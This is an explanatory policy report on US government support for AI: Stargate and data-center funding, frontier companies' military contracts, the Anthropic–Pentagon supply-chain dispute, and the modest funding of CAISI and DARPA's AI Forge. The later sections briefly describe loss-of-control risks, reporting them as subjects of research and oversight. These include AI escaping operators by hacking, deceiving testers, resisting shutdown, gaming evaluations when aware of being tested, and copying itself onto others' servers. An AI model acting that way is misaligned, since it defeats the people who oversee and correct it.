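### Stargate and the question of who pays

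Stargate is the best-known example of private investment that sounds like a government program. On January 21, 2025, Trump stood at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced plans to spend $500 billion, none of it federal money, on AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The main investors were those three companies and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi.

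Trump offered to help with emergency declarations so that the companies could generate their own electricity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said they couldn't have done it without him. But construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun in 2024. The sum was a target that depended on future fundraising, and Elon Musk, a competitor, immediately said that the companies didn't have the money. By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

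Paducah is similar, although the government contributes the land. Its announced cost of more than $100 billion is all private.

Direct federal support has been much smaller. In late 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for transmission lines in the Midwest and South. Both loans are supposed to be repaid, and together they equal about half of one percent of Stargate's headline figure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) also promises loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects, but the order could not create new funds without Congress.

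The largest public contribution may be a tax break that Trump signed into law in July 2025, which lets companies deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the year they start using them. This makes data centers cheaper to finance, but companies in most other industries get the same benefit, so it is weak evidence of how the government viewed AI.

Households may also pay through their electricity bills if utilities spread the cost of new plants and lines across all their customers. This has become a main source of opposition to data centers, along with their water use. Two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, wants a national one lasting 18 months. A national moratorium would slow American AI a great deal, but the group argues for it on grounds of pollution, cost, transparency and risk to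 communities. The administration has responded to the concern about bills with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Energy Department says the Paducah project will meet by generating more power than the campus needs.

### Was AGI the reason?

Neither president cited AGI as a reason. In the opening section of his order, Biden cited military and intelligence uses, economic competition and rivals who were "racing to take the lead". In the accompanying *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) emphasized clean energy and sparing families new costs. Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, likewise cited competitiveness, national security and clean power.

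The details of Biden's order fit a belief in imminent AGI better than his speeches do. The order insisted on data centers that could train the world's best models, which a program for jobs or general economic growth would not need. Biden also wrote of keeping "powerful future systems" from adversaries and of evaluating the capabilities future models might have. The order's 2027 deadline came shortly before the end of the period in which Ben Buchanan, his AI adviser, expected AGI. None of this is proof, because a company that wants to stay competitive also wants its data center quickly, and the AI companies had been asking for help with power since at least September 2024, when their leaders met officials at the White House.

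Trump's documents contain less evidence of a belief in imminent AGI. Neither the Action Plan nor his order mentions AGI, and one of the plan's three signatories, David Sacks, dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff a few weeks later. The plan promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, which is an odd promise from anyone who expects machines to match people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. The order also treats data centers that run finished models the same as those that train new ones.

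People around Trump talked about AGI. At the Stargate announcement, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank said it was coming very soon. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that extremely capable AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and recommended 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. The administration accepted much of the industry's advice on permits and power but did not repeat Anthropic's forecast. Belief in imminent AGI may therefore have shaped the policy indirectly, through companies that wanted electricity partly because they expected AGI soon.

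Rivalry with China explains more of this backing than belief in imminent AGI does. Trump and Energy Secretary Chris Wright have both argued that the country needs AI to keep China from dominating the technology, and Wright gave winning "the AI race" as a reason for the Paducah project. FERC's orders cite the same race, along with bringing factories back to the United States. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) also connects the orders to the industry's demand for "speed to power".

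Jobs also feature prominently in the announcements. Paducah would create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. That is a poor return if jobs are the main goal, though the jobs could still matter to Kentucky's politicians. Representative Andy Barr said he had personally lobbied Wright for the project.

Energy politics may be the best evidence that AGI was not the overriding motive. An official who thought the next three years would settle the balance of power would presumably accept electricity from any source. Biden insisted on new clean power, which would have ruled out an otherwise suitable site with only gas. Trump favored gas, coal and nuclear power, although solar farms with batteries are often quicker to build and gas turbines had waiting lists of several years. Latitude Media's *What Trump's AI Action Plan says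 about energy* describes the plan as confirming the administration's preference for fossil fuels over renewables. Both presidents used AI to promote the energy sources they already liked and accepted some delay to do so.

### Would the data centers have gone up anyway?

Most of the data centers would probably have been built without federal backing. The huge private spending of 2025 came before the new federal programs could have had much effect. Microsoft agreed to buy the power from Three Mile Island in September 2024, over a year before the plant's federal loan. By November 2026, Meta had large buildings standing at its Prometheus campus in Ohio, while the project at the federal Paducah site was five years from completion. Federal policy may matter more later in the decade, once FERC settles the connection rules and if the federal sites open.

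The case that belief in AGI affected policy has to rest on the Biden officials. In their last week in office, they gave two departments six weeks to find sites and set a target of less than three years for running them at full power. They could have left the matter to their successors. They also cared where companies built and under what protection, which market demand alone would not determine. A company short of power in Virginia could take its model weights to the Persian Gulf, where electricity and money are plentiful. Biden's stated goal was that future frontier AI should "continue to be built here".

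Trump was more relaxed about putting data centers abroad. In May 2025, while his departments were looking for federal sites for data centers, he endorsed plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies operating the data centers. This made sense as a way to sell American technology and keep the Gulf states away from Chinese suppliers, but it would be a strange choice for someone who thought those data centers might soon produce AGI.

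## Military and intelligence work by frontier AI companies

While the US government looked for land and electricity for AI companies, those companies were becoming military suppliers. At the start of 2024, OpenAI banned all military use of its models. By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four frontier companies, and in early 2026 it cut off one of them, Anthropic, for refusing to drop its last two limits on how its models could be used. AI companies talk about AGI more than almost anyone, so their announcements are a good place to look for evidence that belief in AGI drove this work.

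### How the companies opened up to the military

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had rewritten the policy, keeping the ban on weapons development but dropping the broader one. OpenAI's spokesperson first said the company wanted rules that were easy to remember. In a later email, OpenAI added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

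Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military AI, objected to the new policy for putting legality ahead of safety, because much warfare is legal. Two years later Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a similar distinction. The change can also be read more simply as a commercial decision. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that it gave OpenAI a way into the lucrative defense market, since the military could now use its models to interpret data or write code.

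On October 24, 2024, the day Biden's security memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster, OpenAI (2024) explained its reasons for working with the government. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and promised to review each proposed use. It gave mild examples, such as translation, logistics and research on reducing civilian harm.

Three larger announcements followed within six weeks. The first, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), offered Meta's Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors. Oracle was already using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Anyone could download Llama, including people in China, so the offer did not give the United States a model that its rivals lacked. Clegg argued that some open model would become the world's standard,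 as Linux and Android had, and that it ought to be American. David Sacks later defended chip exports with much the same argument, which works just as well if AGI is decades away.

On November 7 Anthropic announced an arrangement with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer intelligence and defense agencies the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software. TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) reproduces the announcement. Palantir already had approval for classified work, so agencies could use Claude on networks holding information up to the "secret" level. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) credits this arrangement with spreading Claude widely through the Pentagon, which separately used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence.

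OpenAI went furthest on December 4, when it became a partner of Anduril, a company that builds military drones and air defenses. OpenAI's models were to help Anduril's systems detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI still banned weapons development, and work on a system for stopping drones comes close to that. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, had told The Intercept in January that the new wording might leave room for this kind of work. She thought it would be disingenuous to help run a weapons platform while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

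### What a $200 million ceiling means

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's award had been public for a month.

The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) puts the value of OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, which is the most the government can pay, but lists only $1,999,998, or 1% of that, as "obligated", meaning legally committed so far. Google's award began with the same amount obligated, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), and so did Anthropic's, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, an entry in a procurement database. A fourth agreement on the same terms went to AIQ Phase LLC, apparently a company through which xAI signs contracts. The Pentagon had therefore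 committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

The maximum value of a military contract is normally far higher than the amount committed when it is announced. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Air Force announced a contract worth up to $2.18 billion for new electronics in its training planes and committed $8.8 million, or 0.4% of that maximum.

Spending under OpenAI's agreement doesn't seem to have grown much afterward. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* still showed $2.0 million obligated at the end of March 2026, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. (That figure leaves out anything the Pentagon spends on OpenAI's models under other contracts.)

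An award can also be worth more to a company than its ceiling. All four awards are "other transaction agreements", which let the Pentagon write custom terms for developing a prototype instead of using the standard federal ones (GAO, *Other Transaction Agreements*, 2025). If the prototype works, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. The Pentagon's June 16 notice includes one such contract with Booz Allen, worth up to $96 million, for wireless networks for civilian mariners.

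Even the full $800 million in awards would be only about 0.2% of what Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, too little to bring AGI much closer. The awards sped up the military's use of American AI much more than its development, so they are a weak example of a racing policy.

OpenAI and the Pentagon described their agreement differently. OpenAI (2025) emphasized administrative work, such as helping service members' families get health care, and mentioned cyber defense last. The Pentagon's notice says the prototypes will serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's usage rules applied to the whole agreement, so the Pentagon was still willing at this stage to buy AI on terms that a company had set.

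### AGI is missing from the announcements

| Announcement | Main reasons given | Mentions China? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach to national security, October 2024 | Democracies should lead in AI | No |
| Meta's offer of Llama, November 2024 | American security; an American open standard | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024 | Defense against drones; keeping America's technological edge | Yes |
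| OpenAI's Pentagon award, June 2025 | Less paperwork and better services | No |
| CDAO on the four awards, July 2025 | Faster adoption; advantage over adversaries | No |
| Anthropic on its own award, July 2025 | Responsible use; democratic leadership in AI | No |

None of these announcements mentions AGI. Only two mention China, and companies wrote both. In the more forceful one, Anduril and OpenAI warn of an "accelerating race" in which the United States could lose the edge that has protected it for decades. CDAO (2025) refers only to unnamed adversaries and mostly emphasizes adopting commercial AI quickly.

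Elsewhere, OpenAI does connect AGI with American power. Its security document for partnerships with other countries begins with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The first principle listed for advancing that mission abroad is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". A spokesperson has also called close work with the US government critical to the mission. At least one supplier therefore presents its government work as part of an AGI project, but the Pentagon may have had other reasons for buying.

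Ordinary procurement mostly explains the Pentagon's July awards. The Pentagon had spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through Task Force Lima, and then gave many of its offices a toolkit of commercial models. Breaking Defense describes the awards as the next step, moving from models that answer questions to "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks. Buying from four competitors at once and starting with small prototypes is a sensible way to purchase any software that changes quickly.

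The companies also behaved like software sellers trying to win a large customer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for all three branches to get Claude for $1, according to GSA (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI offered federal, state, local and tribal governments half-price usage and free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Winning government customers can help a company win others, because big corporate clients often take such work as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

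An official who expected AGI within three years would probably have wanted more from these contracts, most obviously early access to unreleased models and protection of their weights from spies. The published descriptions of the awards include no commitment to either. The push for adoption also continued under the next president. Ben Buchanan, who thought AGI was near, helped write the orders to adopt AI faster, and the next administration, whose AI adviser mocked such forecasts, signed the contracts.

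### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The two positions were incompatible, and the dispute escalated within days. Most of these dates come from a later court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

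- February 24: Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses.
- February 26: Anthropic refuses.
- February 27: Hegseth announces on X that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon.
- March 3: Hegseth makes a formal finding that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems creates a significant supply chain risk.
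- March 6: The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Besides ending a contract, the label barred other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Some civilian agencies also stopped using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). It won the first case in late August, when a federal judge in California found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

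Anthropic lost the second case a month later, on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

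Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from contractors' defense work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

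### Caution overridden, or a quarrel about who decides?

Anthropic was already doing a great deal of military work before its dispute with the government, and neither of its prohibitions would have slowed the development of AI, so the dispute was not simply a case of the government punishing a company for being cautious. The ban on mass surveillance concerned what a government might do with a model that worked perfectly. The ban on autonomous weapons resembles caution about the AI itself, but only to the extent that Anthropic doubted how Claude would behave when nobody was checking its decisions.

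OpenAI's deal is the best evidence that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. Yet MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI also announced red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware concluded that the Pentagon had accepted conditions from OpenAI that were "functionally identical" to those it had just refused from Anthropic.

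OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Some American commitments do require it. In November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and OpenAI's limit would then change too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. Sam Altman admitted on March 2 that the deal had been rushed, and OpenAI added tighter wording on surveillance.

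OpenAI kept the power to enforce limits on how its models are used. It supplies them only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it runs and updates the software that checks for forbidden uses. OpenAI could therefore block something the contract allows, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. The terms alone don't explain why OpenAI got a contract and Anthropic got a ban, and by late February the Pentagon seems simply to have trusted OpenAI more.

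The government's argument about control is reasonable, within limits. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), which is sympathetic to the argument, describes it as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble public data about people on a scale that legislators never considered, so a "lawful" standard allows too much. Congress could address both concerns by updating the law.

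The Pentagon's right to choose another supplier doesn't obviously justify barring its contractors from using Claude. The appeals court thought it did, because a contractor's software can create risks inside the Pentagon's systems. Even if that is correct, the Pentagon could have explained the risks to Anthropic and heard its answer before acting. The speed of the decision and the California judge's finding of retaliation suggest that punishment was at least part of the motive.

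The dispute was mostly about authority, but it may still make AI companies less cautious. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that later judged a new model too unreliable for some military task would know it might be punished for refusing. OpenAI evidently saw a problem as well, because it told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply risk and asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

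Belief in imminent AGI could make a government more determined to win such a fight, since a company that could veto military use of AGI would be extraordinarily powerful. But the majority's reasoning concerned software already running in the Pentagon's systems, and it applies to any supplier of important software.

### Does buying AI make the government more careful?

One argument for these contracts is that they show the government what frontier models can do. Anthropic said that under its award it would exchange technical insights and performance data with the Pentagon and work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. OpenAI offered its government customers "insight into what’s coming next". A department that uses the models every day will find failures that a company might not advertise, and its staff will get better at judging the company's promises. The department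 also has some leverage as a customer, whereas the AI Safety Institute's tests depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

The opposing argument is that agencies buy AI because they want to use it. CDAO's stated mission is to accelerate the adoption of AI, so what it learns goes first to people whose job is to get models into use. OpenAI offered its forecasts to help agencies find new uses for its tools, not to help them prepare for dangers. Everyday use is also a poor substitute for testing. Using a model to help soldiers' families find a doctor reveals little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or would evade human control.

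An agency that relies on a model also has a reason to oppose delays. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, even after declaring it a security risk, which suggests that removing it was awkward. If Congress held back new models for safety tests, the Pentagon would have to wait along with other customers. Its interest in speed comes more from dependence than from money, because the four awards are so small.

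So far the Pentagon's interests as a customer seem to have counted for more. In its one public clash with a frontier company, the Pentagon used its buying power to widen what it could do with a model, and gave up the exchange of technical insight that Anthropic had promised. That clash, however, was over how the model could be used, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has pressed any of the four companies to release a model before it was ready.

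The government could get the knowledge without the conflict of interest by keeping its testers separate from its buyers. Biden's memorandum did this only in part. The AI Safety Institute was separate from the buyers, but the memorandum assigned the classified hacking tests to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon and likely to use the same models. Independent testers and overseers would also need the means to keep up with AI. OpenAI has argued that small teams using "paper-era methods" cannot review AI that works at machine speed, and it wants to help oversight bodies build that capacity. If that help includes OpenAI's own models, the overseers will also depend on the company.

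## Federal money and staff for preventing loss of control

The closest thing the US government has to an independent tester of frontier models is a small center in the Commerce Department with about $10 million a year. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of its work concerns misuse of AI by people such as hackers or terrorists. Officials who feared what AGI might do by itself would presumably want work on loss of control in particular.

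### From AISI to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced AISI in November 2023, days after Biden's executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let AISI test their models before and after release. That autumn AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for skill at hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The tests of software and AI development could help show whether an intelligence explosion is near.

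Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign models, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The voluntary agreements remained in place, and by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

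The center has been unstable since. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish as much as possible, but in November the center was still not publishing its findings (ABC News 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

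By then the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of its senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that politics might now influence the center's findings, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money.

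### What the center tests

CAISI's best-known public work compares Chinese models with American ones. The center published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and Senator Ted Budd praised it for warning businesses about the models' security flaws. In October 2026 Scale AI, in partnership with the center, released DualChem, a set of tests that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Trump's June 2026 order assigned a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

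In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requests an extra $16 million and 34 positions for CAISI, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. The listed purposes are testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing Chinese models, and assessing AI progress at home and abroad. Part of the money would fund research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The list does not include loss of control. Two of the new employees would be senior specialists in cyber offense, and no job title refers to control or alignment, though an "AI research scientist" could work on either.

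Some of this testing is still useful against loss of control. An AI system would probably need to hack to escape its operators, so testing whether a model can break into networks measures part of both dangers. But it does not show whether the model would try to escape. To assess that, testers have to look for deception, resistance to shutdown, or behavior that changes when monitoring appears to be absent. CAISI may run such tests privately, but its published priorities don't suggest that they are a large part of its work.

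### Research on interpretability and control

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed loss of control more seriously than the center's new mandate did. It has a section on interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside a model, control, which aims to keep the model within limits people set, and robustness, which aims to stop others from tricking it. The plan's argument for this work was largely military. As Breaking Defense quotes it, experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

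The plan proposed a research program led by DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In January 2026 the organizers of the program, called AI Forge, met with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. They then drew up 15 research problems, according to NSF.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to take part, includes several problems that safety researchers would recognize:

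- To prevent failures like the one in the coin experiment, the guide asks for models that notice when they are unsure and stop to ask a person.
- Agents need secure "sandboxes", which are closed computing environments. Designers should assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, and the guide gives the example of an AI scientist that shows "rogue behavior".
- Operators need ways to correct or pause an agent while it is running.
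- Capable agents can game a test once they realize that they are in one, so researchers need tests that still predict how an agent will behave in real use.

The guide also describes the research as groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". This is the clearest evidence from the Trump administration's research programs that someone was planning for AI much more capable than today's.

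AI Forge is a dual-purpose program. It defines control broadly, as making AI reliably carry out human intent, so a project on a logistics system that misreads orders could qualify. DARPA's program page, *AI Forge*, states the hypothesis that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by companies and agencies. Safety researchers still welcomed the program. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the work crucial to getting alignment research into government and military systems. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also liked the research section of the Action Plan, but wanted more on problems that industry neglects, such as how AI agents behave when they interact.

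The program looks modest. Winning universities get 12 months for each project, according to GovSignals, which runs the program's application site. Granted AI, a commercial listing service, lists awards of $750,000 to $3 million and a deadline of August 24, 2026. DARPA and NSF have announced no overall budget. NSF opened an earlier federal program of this kind in 2023, a $20 million program on the safety of machine learning systems, with some of the money from the charity Open Philanthropy.

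### No public plan for an incident

If an AI system escaped control, someone would have to decide who could order a company to shut it down, who would trace its copies, and what to tell other countries. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the Capitol to discuss such questions. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), finds that the government "has yet to develop robust contingency plans" for future systems that pose systemic risks. It suggests war games, planning for loss of control, and a coordinating hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the report, but it is easy to check that the government has no public plan.

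The nearest substitutes fall well short of a plan. The Action Plan calls for updating the government's playbooks for cyber incidents to account for AI. Those could help investigators find an AI that had copied itself onto other people's servers, but they would not settle whether to shut down a model that millions of businesses rely on. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI, and Trump has asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. A classified plan may exist, but the companies and local officials responsible for carrying it out would need to know their part in advance.

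### Counting the money

Congress has kept the center's funding almost flat. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026. (Each fiscal year starts on October 1 of the year before.) For 2026, though, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's budget office gives the center's current level as $11 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

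The table sets this against federal money for military AI, AI infrastructure and chip enforcement.

| Millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing and control** | | |
| AISI/CAISI | 10 | 10 |
| AI Forge | – | No published figure |
| **Military AI, infrastructure and chips** | | |
| Cyber Command's AI work | 250 | – |
| Energy Department's AI models for science | 150 | – |
| Pentagon awards to four frontier companies | 8 | – |
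| Bureau of Industry and Security | 191 | 235 |

The Cyber Command and Energy Department money comes from the tax and spending law of July 2025, and the agencies can spend it over more than one year. The Energy Department's share is for preparing scientific data and starting work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. That share is 15 times the funding of the center that tests for dangers. The $8 million is what the Pentagon had committed under its four awards. The figure for chip enforcement in 2026 comes from MeriTalk and covers the whole Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices many exports besides chips.

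These figures leave out most military AI spending, which is hidden in the budgets of particular weapons and networks, so no reliable total exists. They also leave out loans for power plants and transmission lines, because the borrowers should repay them, and the tax break for equipment, because nobody has separated out the part that goes to AI. The table also excludes money that officials have only requested or promised, including an extra $16 million for CAISI, an extra $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the pledge described in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

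Over the two years, the items in the lower half add up to $834 million and those in the upper half to $20 million, a ratio of about 42 to 1. That ratio moves a lot with small changes in what it covers:

| What the ratio counts | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The table as it stands | 834 ÷ 20 | 42 to 1 |
| All of NIST's AI work in place of AISI/CAISI | 834 ÷ 107 | 8 to 1 |
| Only a quarter of AISI/CAISI's money, as a guess at the share for loss of control | 834 ÷ 5 | 167 to 1 |
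| No Bureau of Industry and Security | 408 ÷ 20 | 20 to 1 |
| Ten AI Forge awards of $3 million added (an invented number) | 834 ÷ 50 | 17 to 1 |

In each version, the government spends several times as much on the other items, and a full count of military AI would widen the gap. But the results range from 8 to 167, so no single figure can serve as the measure of the government's priorities.

### Does thin spending mean little concern?

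A government could care equally about testing AI models and building data centers and still spend far more on data centers, because they need land, power and hundreds of thousands of chips, while testing needs skilled people and access to a model. NIST expected that the extra $16 million would let CAISI publish eight evaluations in 2027 instead of four. Doubling CAISI's output would thus cost less than 0.02% of the announced price of the Paducah data center.

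Companies also do much of the safety research, and they have the models, the chips and most of the experts. This is a fair reason for the government to spend less. That reason doesn't apply to research that brings a company no profit, and DARPA justifies AI Forge on that ground, calling its chosen problems "underfunded and under-explored". Companies also can't provide an outside check on their own claims.

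Secrecy also makes the totals less reliable. OpenAI has said that CAISI tests its models in classified environments, and the intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on AI. But the classified work that officials have described mostly concerns hacking and weapons, so a large secret program on loss of control is unlikely.

Part of the problem is that NIST has not used all the money it had. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million. The remaining $12.8 million is more than the center's whole annual allocation. NIST had 81 AI positions that year and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, so much of the unspent money was probably just delayed. Marsh names CAISI as one of the offices that would benefit most from more expertise, and warns that federal salaries are low for people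 with these skills. The research scientists in NIST's request would earn about $144,000 to $169,000, and frontier companies pay far more.

The administration still gave the center some priority. CAISI's increase was the only one in a budget request that would have cut NIST by more than half. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June the House Science Committee approved his bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the concern behind the budget request was mostly about Chinese models and misuse.

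The comparison with Britain weakens all these excuses, because its AI Security Institute faces the same low testing costs, secrecy and private research but has a much larger budget. ABC News reports that the American center's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which puts the British figure at around $80 million. The American economy is roughly eight times larger, so Britain spends about 60 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

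That second comparison is too harsh on the United States, because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country testing it. The $80 million itself is a better benchmark, and it is close to what Obernolte suggested. With that much funding, the ratio in the table would fall from 42 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Britain also has its own reasons to spend. It has few frontier companies, so a respected institute is one of its main ways to influence such companies, and much of the institute's work deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

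Even so, Britain has kept loss of control on its agenda since taking "safety" out of its institute's name. It changed the word to "security" in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the US institute's name. That July, Britain launched a fund of about £15 million, some of it from partners, for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

The American funding figures are weak evidence about belief in AGI. The center got about $10 million a year under Biden, whose AI adviser came to expect AGI within a few years, and about the same under Trump, whose AI adviser dismissed the idea. Congress set both amounts, mostly by repeating the previous year's. The center's tasks changed more than its funding. Biden's 2024 memorandum directed the center, then called AISI, to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate AI research. Trump's budget request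 includes neither test among its purposes.

Spending is also a poor measure of the strongest forms of caution, which cost the government very little. Requiring every model to pass a test for loss of control before release would take a law and a few dozen more testers. CAISI has no power to block a release, and since June 2026 it has struggled even to tell the public what it finds.

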